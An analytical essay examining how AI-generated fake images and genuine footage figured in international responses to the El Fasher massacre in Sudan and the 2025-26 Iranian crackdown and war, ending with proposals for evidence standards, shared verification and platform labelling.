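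People also searched Google's maps for massacres after hearing about the Yale findings. A TikTok video of one apparent site had nearly 10 million views within days, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. The National's *Livestock, not mass grave* (2025) reports that the image showed animals at Kumia, south of the city. Belgian fact-checkers thought the site might be a cattle slaughterhouse but could not be certain. The image was genuine, but it dated from March 2024, too early to show the killings.

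### How the RSF's allies used the fakes

The RSF had called atrocity reports fabricated well before these fake images appeared. In August 2025 it dismissed reports that its troops had killed at least 14 civilians near El Fasher, according to Sudans Post's *RSF denies El Fasher massacre amid war crime claims* (2025). The fake images gave its allies examples of fabrication to cite.

On 30 October, Citizen Digital's *The war in Sudan* (2025), an agency text that gives only the RSF's side, quoted officials of Tasis, the political alliance around the RSF. The Tasis spokesman said many of the videos were fabrications by Islamists. An adviser complained that channels had passed off footage of a bombed family in South Kordofan as footage from El Fasher. The adviser may have been right, as some similar complaints were correct.

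Ahmed Eltigani Sid Ahmed, a founder of Tasis, claimed in *حرب الأكاذيب في الفاشر* ("The war of lies in El Fasher", 2025) that Sky News Arabia and Bellingcat had found most of 37 images and videos to be AI-generated, altered or taken from other countries. He therefore called on the United States, Britain, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the UN to withdraw their accusations.

His conclusion doesn't follow even if the count is right. Thirty-seven false items are a reason to give less weight to an unchecked clip from an unknown account, but they have no bearing on a killing that investigators located from a dozen separate videos, or on clusters of bodies in images that Yale obtained itself. Bellingcat, which he cited in support, had itself located the killing of more than 80 people. The RSF also undercut the argument. Burke (2025) reported in *Sudan* that on 31 October, the day after the Tasis spokesman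 blamed Islamists, the RSF said it had detained several of its own fighters over the atrocities, including a man known as Abu Lulu who appears in multiple execution videos.

UAE-based Sky News Arabia ran articles suggesting that the satellite images were fabricated, according to Morocco World News. The New Arab's *Sky News to cut ties with UAE-based Sky News Arabia* (2026) cites reports that Sky, the British partner, would end the joint venture after the channel's coverage drew accusations of genocide denial.

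Other accounts used real images but attributed the abuses to different perpetrators. Middle East Eye's *Emirati, Israeli and far-right influencers 'invented Christian killings in Sudan'* (2025) describes a Beam Reports investigation into a coordinated campaign that reposted images of RSF abuses as Islamist violence against Christians, although more than 90% of Sudanese are Muslim and the war is not a religious one. Dominik Tarczynski, a far-right Polish politician, shared one of the false captions. This tactic may be more effective than denial because the audience doesn't have to disbelieve what it sees.

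### Whether the fakes changed any decision

The fakes came too late to explain the failure to protect El Fasher. The Foreign Office chose its least ambitious option a year before the viral clips appeared, and governments had left the June 2024 resolution unenforced for 16 months. Earlier, in August 2025, a network of fake accounts alleged that the army had carried out a massacre in another city, El Obeid. Misbar's *Fake Social Media Accounts Pushing Pro-UAE Propaganda Across Africa* (2025) reports that Sudanese fact-checkers found no verified evidence of one. Nothing suggests that the allegation influenced officials weighing the danger to El Fasher.

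Fakes could still have affected what governments did afterwards, by giving them an excuse or delaying sanctions. Britain announced sanctions on four senior RSF commanders on 12 December, 47 days after the city fell. The United States sanctioned three on 19 February 2026, 116 days after the fall, according to CFR's *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur*. The UN's sanctions committee listed RSF commanders in February and agreed four more listings on 28 April (FCDO, 2026).

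These responses were slower than the response to Bucha, when the United States imposed new sanctions within days of the first footage. Russia denied the killings in Bucha at least as forcefully as the RSF's allies denied those in El Fasher, so denial is a poor explanation for the difference. Western governments already opposed Russia, whereas the RSF's main backer was their partner.

Identifying individual commanders also takes time. The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) links commanders to particular executions and detention sites by matching faces across verified clips. The State Department barred Elfateh Abdullah Idris Adam, known as Abu Lulu, from the United States because he "brazenly filmed his atrocities", according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. Genuine footage was therefore good enough to support a sanction even while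 many fakes were circulating.

Officials' public statements show no sign of doubt either. When asked about the Yale report in January 2026, Chapman said the government had reviewed it as part of monitoring "credible information" and pointed to the sanctions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Darfur* (2026). Britain and the United States, two of the governments that Sid Ahmed asked to withdraw their accusations, imposed sanctions instead. There is no evidence that any minister privately used the fakes as a reason to wait, though one who did would be unlikely to admit it.

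The effect on public pressure is harder to judge, and the false images may have increased it. The two viral clips of mothers and children implicated the force that really was killing civilians, and the influencer who shared them was asking people to speak up for El Fasher. Misbar's *Satellite Image Does Not Show Recent Blood in Sudan’s El Fasher* (2025) reports that calls to boycott the UAE surged after the city fell. Some of that anger probably came from false images, but nobody has measured how many people later discounted the true ones.

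Raymond thinks public pressure was missing. Twenty years earlier, the Save Darfur campaign had brought students and celebrities onto the streets to demand peacekeepers. This time, he told MPs, neither the British nor the American public made any such demand. He thought things would be different "if people in Manchester were burning Emirates jerseys".

If he is right, the rival view is correct about El Fasher but too quick to conclude that footage can't matter. The British officials who asked Yale to publish its data apparently already believed it, but wanted evidence they could show to other people. Fakes can damage that kind of evidence even when no official is fooled.

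Governments also became somewhat more willing to act after the massacre. Ferguson said it took the fall of El Fasher to create the coalition on atrocity prevention that she and others had been asking for. ICAI's follow-up review found that the Foreign Office had since taken up more of the options from the 2024 paper, including local protection work. The facts about the danger had hardly changed, but the world had now seen the result. Doubt about the footage could in principle have prevented this shift, but evidently did not.

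In June 2026 the RSF was closing in on El Obeid. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told MPs that officials had turned early warnings about the city into specific instructions to British diplomats abroad, which he called a better model. Britain then convened the UN Human Rights Council's emergency session on El Obeid and warned that up to half a million civilians were at risk. However, *UK Fails to Sanction UAE Despite Fears of Imminent Mass Slaughter* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Britain still would not publicly call on the UAE to stop arming the RSF.

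## Iran, 2025 and 2026

In Iran, unlike in Sudan, an outside government threatened force to protect civilians. President Trump made the threat five days into a wave of protests, and the United States attacked eight weeks later. Between the threat and the attack, Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during a communications blackout, while AI-generated videos of the protests spread abroad. If footage of an atrocity, real or fake, can lead to an intervention, the effect should be easier to find in Iran than almost anywhere else.

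### The war of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later. HRANA, a US-based news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, estimated that at least 417 civilians had died.

Some Iranians misjudged the danger during the Israeli bombing. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) describes a man in the Tehran neighbourhood of Sattar Khan who wrote to WITNESS that "Israel has nothing to do with us". Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family in the same neighbourhood. He had reached this view without being misled by a fake. During an internet shutdown he had heard mostly state news, which played down the damage, and afterwards he saw Israeli claims of precision strikes.

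Alimardani and Rigot also describe people who mistakenly thought the government was inflating the death toll, because it had lied so often before. People also distrusted Israel's evacuation notices, which were vague or arrived in the middle of the night, while AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside them. Warnings normally go to governments, but these notices went to the people in danger, who had minutes to judge them. Alimardani and Rigot rely largely on WITNESS's contacts and name nobody who died after ignoring a genuine notice, so the harm caused by this doubt is unknown.

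The first day of the war produced few fakes. Staff at Factnameh, a Canadian-run site that checks claims about Iran, had expected old pictures with new captions. In *The First AI War*, published by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, they recall instead finding a large number of authentic images from residents, some of which people wrongly called fake. Fakes multiplied later, as the shutdown took hold.

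### The protests and the blackout

On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops in protest at inflation and the collapse of the currency. Protests spread to all 31 provinces and soon demanded a change of leadership. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 29 December, President Masoud Pezeshkian called for dialogue.
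- Around 31 December, security forces shot and killed the first protesters, in western and southern provinces.
- On 3 January, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, demanded that "rioters be put in their place".
- On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The killing escalated soon afterwards, as millions of people took to the streets.
- On 9 January, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to end the protests "without any restraint".

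Witnesses told the UN mission that security forces fired rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns into crowds. By 14 January the protests had almost stopped.

Before 8 January, Iranians posted hundreds of videos. After that date, footage came mainly from the few people with Starlink satellite terminals, which are illegal in Iran. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a bulletin for officials who decide asylum claims, notes that these terminals were concentrated in the larger cities, although many of the early deaths happened in small towns. One source travelled about 600 miles to upload a video. Guards at checkpoints searched phones, and some people in Shiraz photographed only the blood on the pavement because raising a phone higher might have given them away.

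### How many people died

The main competing counts come from the government, two human rights groups and a broadcaster. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, published *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026). HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* records the first fifty days in about 1,350 pages. Iran International is a London-based Persian-language broadcaster strongly critical of the Iranian government.

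| Source | Killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | A state foundation's announcement, followed by a list of names |
| Iran Human Rights, 22 January | At least 3,428 | Killings documented through sources it considers reliable |
| HRANA, February | 7,007 | Deaths it confirmed individually; 11,744 more cases under review |
| Iran International, late January | 36,500 | Information it says came from an intelligence report by the Revolutionary Guards |

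These figures count different groups of people. The government included 690 people it called "rioters" and an unknown number of security personnel in its total. HRANA's total includes 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 civilians who were not protesting, and 207 members of government forces. HRANA and Iran Human Rights both present their counts as minimums. The UN mission asked the government for details of the protest deaths and of any investigations, but did not receive the underlying information.

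Other high estimates rested on anonymous sources. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* lists several from mid-January, including a CBS News report of about 20,000 deaths that cited two sources inside Iran. Time magazine later quoted two health ministry officials who thought up to 30,000 people could have died on 8 and 9 January alone. Iran International acknowledged that even the security agencies did not seem to know the exact number.

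HRANA's files are a reason for caution about the highest figures. On 28 January, it had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating 17,091 more. By late February, the confirmed total had risen by 786, while the number under review had fallen by 5,347. Most of the cases no longer under review had not been confirmed as deaths, perhaps because they were duplicates. Even if HRANA confirmed every remaining case, its total would be 18,751. Iran International's figure could be right only if nearly that many more people had died without appearing in HRANA's files. That could happen in a blackout where families buried victims quietly, but nobody has shown that it did.

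Israeli intelligence put the toll at 5,000 in mid-January. The estimate was early and probably too low, but it counts against the highest claims because Israel had a strong incentive to make Iran look bad. Iran's official figure is also too low. Iran International's *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran's official tally* (2026) reports that the broadcaster had documented more than 6,000 deaths missing from the official list. The public evidence best supports a total between 7,000 and about 19,000.

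The dispute over the death toll hardly affects whether this was a mass atrocity. HRANA's minimum is about seven times the Early Warning Project's threshold of 1,000 deaths for a mass killing. Khamenei acknowledged on 17 January that "thousands of people" had died. His government mainly disputed who was responsible, blaming terrorists whom it said the United States and Israel had trained and armed.

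### What footage could settle

On 25 January the commander of Iran's special police forces said that officers had used no firearms against protesters, only equipment such as water cannon and paintball guns. Footage was most useful for rebutting this denial. Human rights groups had verified video of security forces shooting at crowds and fleeing people in Tehran, Mashhad, Hamedan, Karaj and Fardis. The UN mission supported this with interviews and photographs of ammunition for Kalashnikov-type rifles.

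Videos from the Kahrizak forensic centre near Tehran also showed that the toll in the capital was large. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) verified three clips, captioned as filmed there on 10 January, that an Iranian activist abroad shared four days later. The BBC then published leaked photographs showing the faces of hundreds of the dead.

No amount of such footage could establish a national death toll, because a morgue video covers one building on one day and two videos may show the same bodies. Counting the visible dead, as French analysts did after Ghouta, would have given a minimum for Tehran but almost no information about deaths in small towns.

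The UN mission also had too few people to check the footage. A UN hiring freeze kept its staff at no more than 60% of full strength, and at about 20% for several months. It never had a second interpreter during its mandate, and for five months it had no interpreter between English and Persian. The mission reviewed hundreds of videos and verified them as far as it could. More staff might have sped up its findings more than better detection software would have.

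### Fakes during the crackdown

Supporters of both sides made fakes. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that by 14 January the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated protest videos, with about 3.5 million views in total. NewsGuard did not claim to have found them all.

DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced a popular video of a night march lit by thousands of phones to a woman who said she had made it with AI because Iran's protests inspired her. Her post had more than 60 million views, but many people who copied the video left out her explanation. Another AI video showed a vast crowd carrying an Iranian flag at a supposed pro-government rally. A third clip, captioned as protesters taking down the flag at a Revolutionary Guards headquarters, was real footage from Nepal.

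The phone-light video gave a false picture of a march, but huge crowds did turn out. An analyst who believed it would have been right that protests were happening, but might have misjudged their size. Nobody needed any of these clips to be convinced that Iranians were protesting.

The blackout made real protests harder to verify than staged support. State media and international photo agencies covered the government's rallies openly, so fact-checkers could easily confirm them. Factnameh's editor told DW that protest videos were hard to verify because there was little other material to compare them with. An analyst who counted only verified footage would therefore have overestimated support for the government.

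According to DW, a supplier called SalamPix distributed AI-generated images of January's shootings through photo agencies, with captions giving a date and place. The Dutch agency ANP later removed about 1,000 photographs of Iran from its files. News editors tend to trust pictures with agency captions, so these images could have passed checks that would catch a fake from an anonymous account. Al Bawaba's *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran* (2026) reports accusations that Israel's official Persian-language account also posted a manipulated or generated image, showing police confronting protesters, but the article cites critics' impressions rather than a forensic finding.

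The clearest damage came from a fake image of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) found that government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from Kahrizak. Confirming the real scene took a team of France 24 journalists who already had several other videos of it, some filmed in the same courtyard.

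### What Washington threatened and promised

Trump threatened Iran over its weapons before he threatened it over the protesters. On 29 December 2025, one day into the protests and before anyone had died in them, he threatened new strikes, beside Netanyahu in Florida, if Iran rebuilt its missile or nuclear programmes.

Trump made the first threat on behalf of protesters on 2 January, writing that the United States would "come to their rescue" if Iran killed peaceful protesters and that it was "locked and loaded". Only a handful of deaths had been reported by then. The threat did not prevent the killings of 8 and 9 January.

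On 13 January, when most of the victims were already dead, Trump told Iranians to keep protesting and wrote "HELP IS ON ITS WAY". The next day he said he had learned from sources on the other side that the killing had stopped and that Iran had no plan for executions. He did not order a strike. On 16 January, when asked who had persuaded him, he said he had convinced himself, and that Iran had cancelled more than 800 hangings.

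The claim that Iran had halted 800 executions had more visible influence on Trump's stated reasoning than any video. The Home Office cites reports that Iran did so after the US threats, but Iran's top prosecutor called the claim completely false. Trump also had other possible reasons to hold back, since Gulf governments had urged restraint and the United States had few ships nearby. If he did rely on the assurance that there would be no executions, it did not hold, and by September 2026 Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

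Some protesters may have taken greater risks because they expected American help, as Kuperman's theory of moral hazard would predict. But the exiled opposition figure Reza Pahlavi had called people onto the streets for the evenings of 8 and 9 January, and anger at the government was intense. Nobody has measured how much Trump's promise contributed.

Once warships were on their way, the stated purpose changed. On 22 January Trump spoke of an "armada" heading for the region. On 28 January, with the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in place, he demanded a deal with "NO NUCLEAR WEAPONS" and warned that the next attack would be far worse than June's, in a post that did not mention protesters. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators the same day that US forces had to be able to defend the tens of thousands of American troops within Iran's reach. In early February, Rubio said talks would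 have to cover Iran's treatment of its people, along with missiles, support for armed groups and the nuclear programme. The talks in Oman and Geneva centred on the nuclear programme. The United States later sent a second carrier.

### The attack of 28 February

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after a round of talks. The opening strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at countries hosting American forces, and within days the fighting involved more than ten countries.

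In a video message that morning, Trump said the objective was to defend Americans by eliminating "imminent threats" from Iran's government. He spoke mostly about nuclear weapons, missiles, Iran's navy and its record of attacks on Americans. He also said Iran had recently killed tens of thousands of its own citizens as they protested, and he told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was done. Netanyahu cited an existential threat to Israel and said the operation would create the conditions for Iranians to decide their own future. Iran's government called the attack unprovoked and illegal, noted that negotiations were under way, and maintained it did not want nuclear weapons.

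On 2 March, Rubio gave a different explanation for the timing. He said the administration knew that Israel was about to strike and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, so it acted first to reduce casualties. Trump contradicted this the next day, saying that he might have forced Israel's hand. Neither explanation depended on the January killings.

Trump said he wanted Iranians to overthrow their government. The killings were both a reason to want that and a sign that Iranians might try, so atrocity and strategy are hard to separate as motives in this respect. But a government that mainly wanted to protect civilians would have had most reason to act on 9 January, and by the end of February the protests had been over for six weeks. Only preventable harm counts in the threshold model, and strikes in late February could have prevented future repression and some executions, but not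 the massacre.

### Whether footage changed the decision

By December 2026, no public record had shown that a video or image, real or fake, changed the American decision to attack or its date. Officials' stated reasons are incomplete evidence, but several public facts make it unlikely that footage was decisive.

Trump had threatened to strike Iran over weapons before any protesters died, and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, when there was no massacre to respond to. He also made his first promise to protesters before the worst footage existed. His policy did not visibly change when fact-checkers exposed AI-generated protest videos in mid-January 2026.

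A comparison with 2019 gives weaker support for the same conclusion. That November, Iranian forces killed hundreds of protesters during an earlier internet shutdown, and Reuters later reported a toll of about 1,500. Trump, who was also president then, responded with sanctions. The killings of 2026 were much larger and produced more graphic footage, but Iran was also much weaker militarily after the June 2025 war. Either difference could explain the different response.

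The killings, rather than any particular clip of them, probably affected the timing of the war. Trump had made a public promise, and failing to act on it would have hurt him politically. The first carrier set out for the region soon after the crackdown. Without the protests, a confrontation over missiles and uranium might have come months later or taken another form. This is a guess, since Trump gave several reasons for acting, but it fits the order of events better than the theory that a video started the war.

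Exaggeration about the killings came closer than fabrication to influencing the case for war. On 24 February Trump told Congress, without naming a source, that Iran had killed at least 32,000 protesters. That was more than four times HRANA's confirmed total and nearly twice the figure HRANA would reach if it confirmed every case under review. He repeated the claim as "tens of thousands" when he announced the attack, although the confirmed total was already high enough to support any argument he was making. The 32,000 figure did not come from a video, so a synthetic media detector could not have checked it.

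Doubt about footage did not prevent Washington from acting either. No senior American official cited uncertainty about the evidence as a reason for not striking in January. To stop the killing, the United States would have had to decide to intervene within about two days, during a blackout and with almost no forces in position.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the attack, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Six months later, the UN mission put the toll at more than 150 people, about 120 of them children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

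Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated, but journalists checked it and found it authentic. Alimardani and Rigot observe that the government, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence, now saw its evidence dismissed in the same way. This harmed the bereaved families, because strangers were telling them that their children's funerals were invented.

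The people who rejected the graves photograph had a sensible reason to distrust its source, because Iran's government had just killed thousands of protesters and lied about how. That distrust should have led them to look for other evidence, and there was plenty. Satellite images showed the damage. A video released by an Iranian news agency showed a missile hitting the military site beside the school. Investigators identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, and of the countries then attacking Iran, only the United States has Tomahawks.

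Chopra reports that an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's backpack smeared with blood and dust, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. One Reddit user thought the meaning was real even if the picture wasn't. The strike had happened, so Iran didn't need a fake to prove it, and using one gave doubters a reason to question the graves. Tuquero (2026), writing for PolitiFact, found that Iranian state-affiliated channels released AI-generated imagery throughout the early weeks of the war.

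On 7 March Trump said that, based on what he had seen, Iran had hit the school in Minab. Within days, the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Trump also called AI a "disinformation weapon" that Iran used well, and wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning. Iran did spread such fakes, so his complaint was partly fair, but it could also lead Americans to disbelieve true reports like the one from Minab.

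In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the strike on the school. It also cited a strike in Lamard that spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 civilians. The false accusation about the graves did not prevent that finding. There is no sign that the genuine photograph shortened the war.

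### Fakes and executions after the ceasefire

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. Two days later the American commentator Eyal Yakoby posted the image of blood-soaked Tehran streets described earlier. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify flagged it within hours, and Yakoby deleted it. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* lists the signs of AI generation: a broom that merged into a hose, lines that did not meet at a common vanishing point, and shop signs that made no sense in Persian.

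This picture came three months after the killings and nearly six weeks after the attack, so it can't have contributed to either. It showed something that really happened, since a witness in Tehran had watched cleaning crews wash blood from her street. Alimardani and Rigot's view that it helped Iran's government dismiss true reports is plausible, but they cite no official who mentioned it. The better-documented example is in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026), which reports that the broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guards base, supposedly to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary issued a formal statement exposing the video as fake and used it to dismiss reports about its prisons in general.

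On 21 April, hours before scheduled talks with Iran in Islamabad, Trump posted a collage of eight women and asked Iran's leaders to release them. The post included Yakoby's claim that Iran was about to hang all eight. The photographs were real, but someone had retouched them with AI so heavily that they looked artificial. Iran's judiciary called the claim "fake news" and said that some of the women were free and the others faced prison at most.

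Both governments were wrong. Human rights groups had confirmed a death sentence for one of the women, Bita Hemmati, and another faced a charge that can carry the death penalty. Two of the women were out on bail. The next day Trump announced that Iran had agreed to free four and jail the other four for a month. No court record, rights group or reporter supported those numbers. An Iranian embassy then mocked the appeal with eight AI-generated women and invited Trump to save them.

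The collage is the closest example in the Iran case of manipulation by an altered image. A president used it in diplomacy without verification, and it led to a public request, but the request required little of the United States and the talks were already arranged. The collage may have done more harm to Hemmati, since Iran's government could point to the false claims about the others instead of answering for her sentence.

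The ceasefire did not end the conflict, and in a September report the UN mission was still calling on all sides to stop fighting. The mission also found that Iran's crackdown had involved killings on a massive scale in every province, and that many of the abuses amounted to crimes against humanity. In July, it had appealed on behalf of ten young men sentenced to death over a protest in Isfahan (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urgently Calls on Iran to Immediately Halt Executions*, 2026). By September, more than 70 people, including three boys, were at imminent risk of execution.

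## What institutions can do

Reform can help in a limited set of cases, where a government would act on evidence it trusted or where a false story could change a close decision. Better verification would probably not have saved El Fasher, where officials already believed the warnings, or changed the American decision on Iran.

### Evidence standards agreed before a crisis

A government could decide in advance how much evidence it wants before taking each kind of measure. Mild, reversible measures would need little and force would need a great deal, as the threshold for action implies. No government appears to have published such a scale for atrocities. One might look like this:

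| Measure | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|
| Ordering satellite images, requesting access, a conditional statement | One unverified clip from a high-risk country |
| Moving peacekeepers or aircraft closer | Two independent kinds of evidence that killing is likely or under way |
| Freezing a commander's assets | Evidence that identifies the commander, checked against a second source |
| Air strikes | Several kinds of evidence that also show who was responsible, at least one of them beyond a forger's reach |

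Courts already require stronger evidence as a case advances. As Dashti explains, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) send a case to trial if there are substantial grounds to believe the accused committed the crime, but convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Invented figures show why a single bar for every measure would work badly. Suppose that within a week of a real atrocity there is a 60% chance of incriminating satellite images, a 50% chance of verified footage and a 40% chance of hospital records. When there has been no atrocity, the chances of misleading evidence of each kind are 5%, 30% and 5%. If the three kinds are independent of one another, the results are:

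| Kinds of evidence required | Chance of meeting the bar after a real atrocity | Chance of meeting it with no atrocity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 88% | 37% |
| At least two | 50% | 3% |
| All three | 12% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring two kinds of evidence removes most false alarms and is a sensible minimum for a measure with serious consequences. But if a government applied the same rule to public statements, it would make no statement during the first week in half of all real atrocities.

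Standards are easy to write. Their main danger is that an unwilling government will use them as a reason to wait. British officials applied an informal standard of this kind when they told people warning about El Fasher to speak up only when they were sure, and it delayed warnings. A deadline would make it harder to use standards this way. For example, if the evidence met the bar for a mild measure and the government had done nothing after three days, a minister would have to explain why to parliament. This wouldn't force anyone to act, but it would make it harder for a government to present unwillingness as doubt.

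### Assessments that don't depend on one clip

Before publishing an assessment, analysts can remove each clip in turn, then all the clips from each source or network together, and check whether the conclusion changes. The American case on Ghouta would probably have passed this test, because the evidence from patients and the intelligence supported the same conclusion without the videos.

This test protects a government from being manipulated by a single convincing fake. It also reduces paralysis, because when someone exposes one clip as false, the government can show that its conclusion did not depend on that clip.

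Outsiders can check a government's assessment only if it publishes its method, including how many clips it used, how many it traced to their sources and what else it relied on. Human Rights Watch published much more of this information about the Al-Ahli explosion than the British and American governments did about Ghouta. Publication can expose secret methods, which is why Yale's Nathaniel Raymond withheld his phone data on the RSF. Forgers can also learn from a published method which details to get right.

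A strict version of the test could do serious harm in a sealed-off region, where one clip may be the only evidence that gets out. If analysts had to discard any conclusion that depended on that clip, the perpetrators who cut communications most thoroughly would benefit most. Analysts should therefore report less confidence in a conclusion that fails the test. Such a conclusion could still justify mild measures, but not severe ones.

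### Shared rapid verification

Few small newsrooms or foreign ministries can afford their own forensic specialists, but many could share them. WITNESS has tried this since March 2023 with its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups to outside experts. GIJN reports that about 40 experts took part in the pilot. They analysed dozens of clips and investigated six high-impact cases in depth.

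WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* covers roughly the first two years and gives percentages but no total number of cases. Audio recordings made up 64% of cases, videos 31% and images 5%. Partners in Africa sent 30%, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. Some of the most advanced detectors failed to give reliable results in 36% of cases. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as analysing metadata or tracking related accounts.

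Many of the published cases are supposed leaks of politicians' conversations, so they are weak evidence of how the Force would handle footage of a massacre. Conflict footage is probably harder to assess. Wojciak and anlen (2025) explain in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that many detectors analyse faces and don't work on explosions, fires or night-time operations. The disputed clip of the strike on Borhan Street in Tehran was a recording of a monitor playing CCTV footage. According to anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, some experts declined cases where the file's quality was too poor for a reliable result.

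The Force had a clearer result with the Israeli video of the strike on Evin Prison, which it judged likely to be AI-made. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the clip contained still images of the prison gates from an article published in 2021. But the video had already spread widely. WITNESS acknowledges in its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) that requests usually arrive after a clip has circulated widely, so even a correct verdict has limited effect.

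Rapid verification may do more to reduce paralysis. WITNESS says that roughly a third of the genuine videos in recent cases sent to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force had been publicly dismissed as AI-generated. That share is probably higher than for footage in general, because people send the Force clips that are already in dispute, but it still shows a demand for experts who can defend real footage. Proving a clip authentic is slower than exposing a fake, since Wojciak and anlen found that it takes deeper analysis and knowledge of the place.

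A central verifier can also lose public trust or come under political pressure. WITNESS campaigns on human rights and lobbies technology companies, so a government it contradicted could easily call it partisan. Independent teams that publish separate findings, including their disagreements, would be harder to capture than a single office. But they would be slower, and a government that wanted to wait could cite their disagreements.

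Publishing the evidence doesn't always win trust either. The supposed heatmap analysis from Iran was used against photographs of a strike in Tehran's Niloofar Square in March 2026. Specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the analysis did not look like genuine forensic output, and a second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. The first photographer, Erfan Kouchari, posted his original and edited versions side by side but did not expect even the raw files to persuade his accusers. The same month, another account ran forensic software on a screenshot of an Instagram post and declared a New York Times photograph fabricated, in a thread that had more than 600,000 views.

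Experts can probably persuade officials more easily than a hostile public, because officials can question them directly. But the Force was built for journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups. A government that wanted a similar service for decisions about intervention would have to arrange it beforehand, with experts on call and a secure way to receive original files.

### People who film, archive and testify

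Investigators depend on local people to record events, keep the original files and explain what they show. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) argue in *Digital Evidence* that efforts to make digital evidence acceptable to international courts moved expertise from these people towards institutions in rich countries. They want the skills and tools returned to local people.

Their main success story is the Rohingya Genocide Archive, which WITNESS set up with the news site Rohingya Vision after the Myanmar military's 2017 attacks. WITNESS trained Rohingya archivists to preserve and catalogue videos that platforms might delete or that existed only on witnesses' phones. The archivists knew, for example, that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were separate village tracts, while an outsider might have treated one name as a misspelling of the other.

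Some villages had disappeared under military bases, and maps used the government's names rather than the Rohingya ones, so even archivists born in those villages had trouble finding them on a digital map. People who remembered where the villages had stood travelled there and sent back coordinates, supplying knowledge that no detector or satellite image could have provided.

The Nigerian case shows that a recording alone may not be enough to establish what happened. On 20 October 2020, soldiers fired on people protesting against police abuses at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos. A musician known as DJ Switch streamed it live on Instagram, partly so that nobody could change the story later. The army first denied being there and later admitted it, while the information minister accused DJ Switch of spreading fake news. A month after the shooting, CNN corroborated the protesters' videos and linked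 bullet casings at the scene to the Nigerian military. Activists saw this as vindication, but they had depended on a wealthy foreign broadcaster for it.

Hamilton and Okeowo think most communities need basic skills, such as searching for earlier copies of an image, more than advanced software. Some communities told them that AI-made reconstructions would only increase scepticism. Training in basic skills is cheap and would reduce paralysis by getting verified material to officials sooner. It would also help against manipulation, because local people are often the first to notice that a street in a clip looks wrong.

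The evidence comes from two cases, and neither shows whether trained groups influenced a foreign government. Okeowo also works for WITNESS, which supported both groups. A more serious problem is that victims of an attack are also parties to the conflict. A foreign ministry may discount an archive they compiled, and a forger could pass false clips to archivists who have good reason to believe them. Archivists can reduce some of this doubt by letting outsiders inspect original files and by recording rejected clips as well as accepted ones. But keeping originals and names is dangerous, because anyone who seized the archive could identify the witnesses.

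### What platforms owe their users

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings with the caption "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views. The user who posted it was in the Philippines. AFP had identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated.

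The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, later examined how the company had handled the video. According to its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. Software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because they receive more material than they can check. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) states that the company removes misinformation when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and that this video did not break its rules.

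The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but ruled in March 2026 that it should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. By then almost nine months had passed. Meta removed the page and disabled three linked accounts only after the Board asked about them. Weeks after the original post, the Board's researchers also found several other copies of the video on Meta's platforms, none labelled.

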